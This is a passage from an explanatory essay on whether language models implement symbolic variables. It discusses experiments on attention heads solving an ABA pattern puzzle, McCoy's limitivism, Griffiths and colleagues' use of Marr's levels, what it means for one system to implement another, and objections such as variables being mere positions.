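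They favour limitivism. As evidence against eliminativism, they show that they could replace a network's vectors with ones computed from a symbolic formula, and edit single parts of a structure, with the expected effect on behaviour. As evidence against implementationalism, they note that the match was imperfect. Some edits to GPT-OSS failed, whereas they would expect a true symbol system to respond correctly every time.

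That last step is weaker than it looks, because some edits would also fail if GPT-OSS contained an exact symbol system and the researchers had described its roles slightly wrongly. Their other argument, that decoders did better with the formula's vectors than with a model's own, doesn't have this problem.

Limitivism is hard to refute until its supporters say which limit they mean. McCoy and colleagues list more training, more computation (for instance, in larger networks), higher numerical precision and less noise as candidates, without choosing between them. Experiments on the ABA heads could test at least one of these. Wessel's transplants between prompts with different tokens worked fully in Llama 3.1-8B but only partly in two smaller models. Those models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. Repeating the transplants across several sizes of one family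 would show whether the variable becomes more independent of its tokens as networks grow.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network that implements symbols only approximately might degrade gradually, making it more robust to some kinds of noise than a conventional program. Its departures from exact rules might also help it handle the parts of language that are fuzzy or statistical.

Their results raise a puzzle about recombination, which they also discuss. If networks represent fillers and roles separately, they should handle new combinations well, but many studies have found that they often don't. For example, networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences often made errors when it appeared as the object.

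McCoy and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table, and training has to shape each entry. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would have been arbitrary and the arithmetic would have failed. A network could likewise have neatly composed representations of the combinations it has met and nothing sensible for the rest. The tests on new pairs of fillers and roles don't rule this out, because the pairs were new only to the formula, not to the network. The network therefore has to show recombination in its behaviour as well. The ABA puzzle tests this for single tokens, because the tokens are drawn at random and a model is very unlikely to have seen the resulting combinations.

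### Marr's levels

Some of the disagreement may come from people describing the same system at different levels. In the early 1980s the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. In his example of bird flight, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while their feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. The table applies the levels to the ABA puzzle.

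| Level | Question | Answer for the ABA puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Continue the last line by the rule that the complete lines follow |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Label, predict and fetch, or perhaps "copy the token four places back" |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | The chips that run the model |

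In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Taylor Webb place symbolic systems at the computational level, as descriptions of the problems that minds and networks have to solve. They place neural processes at the algorithmic level, as the way minds and networks approximate the solutions.

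Griffiths and colleagues start by arguing that formal descriptions are ambiguous. Logic can describe the problem a person faces, or it can describe how the person's mind works, applying rules of inference one by one. Evidence that people reason roughly as logic prescribes fits both claims. Neural networks now show the abilities that once seemed to require symbolic steps, so behaviour is no longer evidence for the second claim over the first. People also depart from symbolic ideals, and the paper cites studies in which networks trained to behave symbolically captured the variety of human responses better than purely symbolic models.

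Symbols remain important in their account because the networks that show these abilities learned from data that symbolic systems generated, including natural language, computer code and mathematics. Describing such a system can partly explain a network that approximates it.

### Whether the views conflict

Taylor Webb co-wrote both the Griffiths paper and the Yang paper, and Thomas McCoy co-wrote both the Griffiths paper and the study of implicit symbolic structure. At first sight, both seem to be on two sides of a disagreement. Griffiths and colleagues put neural processes at the algorithmic level. Yang and colleagues put symbols there, since variables, pointers and retrieval are representations and steps. McCoy and colleagues address this contrast by saying that symbols matter in the training of networks, for which they cite Griffiths and colleagues, and also in networks' internal processing.

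Most of the conflict disappears on a closer reading. Griffiths and colleagues don't deny that there are symbols at the algorithmic level. They say that supporting this claim will take new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks produce these behaviours by implementing symbolic systems. Causal experiments on attention heads and edits to internal vectors are attempts to provide these. In surveying such work, they write that function vectors can be "directly interpreted as implementing forms of symbol processing". They expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks that simply implement symbol systems and networks that make symbols unnecessary, which leaves room for limitivism. Their main subject is also the human mind, and heads found in Llama are at best indirect evidence about that.

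The remaining disagreement is about whether behaviour alone is evidence of symbol processing. Yang and colleagues say that reliably solving the ABA puzzle in itself strongly suggests some form of symbol processing, but Griffiths and colleagues reject this kind of inference. Li and Webb's networks that solved new prompts with low flip rates are a reason to be cautious about it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably not accept the division of labour that Griffiths and colleagues propose, because their own claim was about the operations a mind performs on its representations, which is roughly Marr's algorithmic level. By their standards, using symbols only to describe the problem would mean conceding the argument to the connectionists.

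### When one system implements another

Several of these positions depend on what "implement" means. Griffiths and colleagues say that progress will need philosophical as well as technical work on when one kind of system implements another.

On a simple account, a system implements a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the steps of the two match. For the ABA puzzle, the mapping would translate some states of the symbol abstraction heads as A and others as B. But the claim is empty if the mapping has too few restrictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a loose definition, every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple type of abstract machine. Sutter and colleagues showed the same problem in language models when they used unrestricted mappings to fit an algorithm to random weights.

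The claim is substantive if the mapping is simple, the researcher fixes it before the test, and it still works on new inputs and after interventions. The evidence from the ABA puzzle meets these standards fairly well. The linear decoder worked across prompts that had no tokens in common, and Wessel's transplants did so at least in part.

But the mapping for Llama is still far from complete. It covers only certain heads at certain positions, and it leaves out whatever marks the unfinished line as the one to answer. The network that Smolensky and colleagues compiled from a symbolic program is a clear case of implementation, because its mapping covers every layer and every position.

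A single system can also implement more than one program. If "predict A, then fetch what A stands for" and "predict *first item*, then fetch it" go through matching states on every prompt tried so far, Llama implements both equally well on those prompts. So Llama can implement a symbolic program even when it is unclear which program describes it best.

### Whether the variable is only a position

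Well-known sceptics of neural networks don't appear to have published a detailed reply to Yang and colleagues, so the main objections come from the experiments themselves and from related debates. The most serious is that what looks like a variable A may be only a pointer to a position, such as "first item on the line".

Yang and colleagues say that relative position is exactly the information a model needs to compute the variable, and this holds up under their own definition. "The first item on this line" satisfies invariance because it doesn't depend on which token is there, and it satisfies indirection because it refers to content stored elsewhere. A programmer's variable is also a name for a location whose contents can change.

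The objection therefore shows that their test is easier to pass than the word "symbol" suggests, not that the mechanism fails it. In algebra, a letter can occur in several places, and it has the same value in each. A system that has only positions can point to the first or second item of AABA, but it can't represent them as the same variable.

Copying the output of the symbolic induction heads from one prompt into another could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a model reads several complete AABA lines and is about to predict the last item of an unfinished one. In terms of the toy heads, the fourth item of each complete line matches the first and second items equally well, so its positional label would be half "first" and half "second", or (0.5, 0.5). The experimenter copies the heads' output into a prompt that ends with "ks ^ ixe ^". If the output represents A, the model should answer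 "ks". If it represents an equal mixture of "first" and "second", the model should be about equally likely to answer "ks" or "ixe".

Nobody seems to have tried this test, and it has weaknesses. It would show nothing if the early heads matched only the first item, since both accounts would then predict "ks". A failure might also mean only that labels from four-item lines don't work in three-item ones. Even so, a clear preference for "ks", together with evidence that the early heads attended to both copies, would be better support for a variable than anything reported so far.

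### Imperfect symbols in people and models

Another objection is that a representation isn't a proper symbol if it carries traces of the token filling it. Yang and colleagues point out that human reasoning also shows content effects, so the question of whether symbols are exact or approximate arises for people too.

Marcus thinks people have rules over variables, but he doesn't claim that everything people learn has this form. In an experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan, people used a computer mouse to point at targets while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. People adjusted their movements most near those locations and much less further away, so they had learned something local rather than a rule for all positions. Whether people or models generalise to every case therefore has to be tested in each domain.

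In the essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), Andrew Lampinen, the first author of the study of content effects, goes further and argues that classical symbol manipulation isn't innate in people, who learn it with effort, largely by using external tools such as written equations. With practice, they internalise an approximation of these tools. As evidence, the essay describes an experiment in which people worked through examples of a simple kind of mathematical group, then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also make errors in published proofs, which would be surprising if they reasoned with an exact symbol system.

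The essay appeared after a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. Lampinen says that such successes are not "any sort of victory for symbolic accounts of cognition". In 2024, Google DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad reasoned in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, and reached the silver-medal standard. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard.

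Lampinen's essay doesn't discuss Yang and colleagues, but the two accounts are partly compatible, because an internalised approximation of a symbol system could look much like the heads in Llama. The infant results are harder for Lampinen's account to explain, because the infants told ABA from ABB long before they could have practised with equations. But noticing a broken pattern is much simpler than the formal reasoning Lampinen has in mind.

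If people make reasoning errors because their symbols are approximate, then approximate symbols are enough for human-like reasoning, and Llama's symbols don't need to be perfect. But human errors also weaken the original reason for believing that people use symbols at all. And even if people and models are similarly imperfect, their mechanisms may differ, as their different errors on Wason's card puzzle suggest.

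### A simple task, and labels chosen in advance

Wessel's comparison of the puzzle to copying a column of a table suggests another objection. Tables, lists and code are common in training text, so a model could have learned to fill in a column without learning anything about variables.

The rules are simple partly by design. Marcus concentrated on functions like identity because memory can't produce the right output for a new input. A model that copies a column whatever it contains has passed that test, and it needs some kind of pointer to do it. It doesn't need the variables A and B, though, so the pointer may be only a position. Tasks that go beyond copying would be better evidence for variables, but the results on them are weaker. For instance, the retrieval heads for word pairs were mostly different from those for the ABA puzzle.

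The last objection is that a researcher who looks only for a predicted pattern may find it and miss a better description. Yang and colleagues decided in advance what A and B were, where each kind of head should act, and what answer a successful patch should produce. They then named the heads after the roles in their hypothesis.

The predictions could have failed, however. One of the two considered for the symbolic induction heads, that they match on the previous variable, did fail. Causal head gating, which doesn't start from a hypothesis about what the heads do, also rated the significant heads as helpful. These results are good evidence that the right heads were found, but they don't show that the heads are named correctly, because a head that carries "first item" would pass all of these tests and still be called "symbolic".

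McCoy and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they have to propose the roles before fitting their formula. Some of the role schemes they tried fitted badly, so the choice isn't arbitrary, but the network may use a scheme that researchers haven't thought of. They suggest developing a version of the method that finds fillers and roles without researchers proposing them first. Applied to the ABA puzzle, it might recover two roles that stay the same across layouts, or three positions on a line, or something that nobody has proposed.
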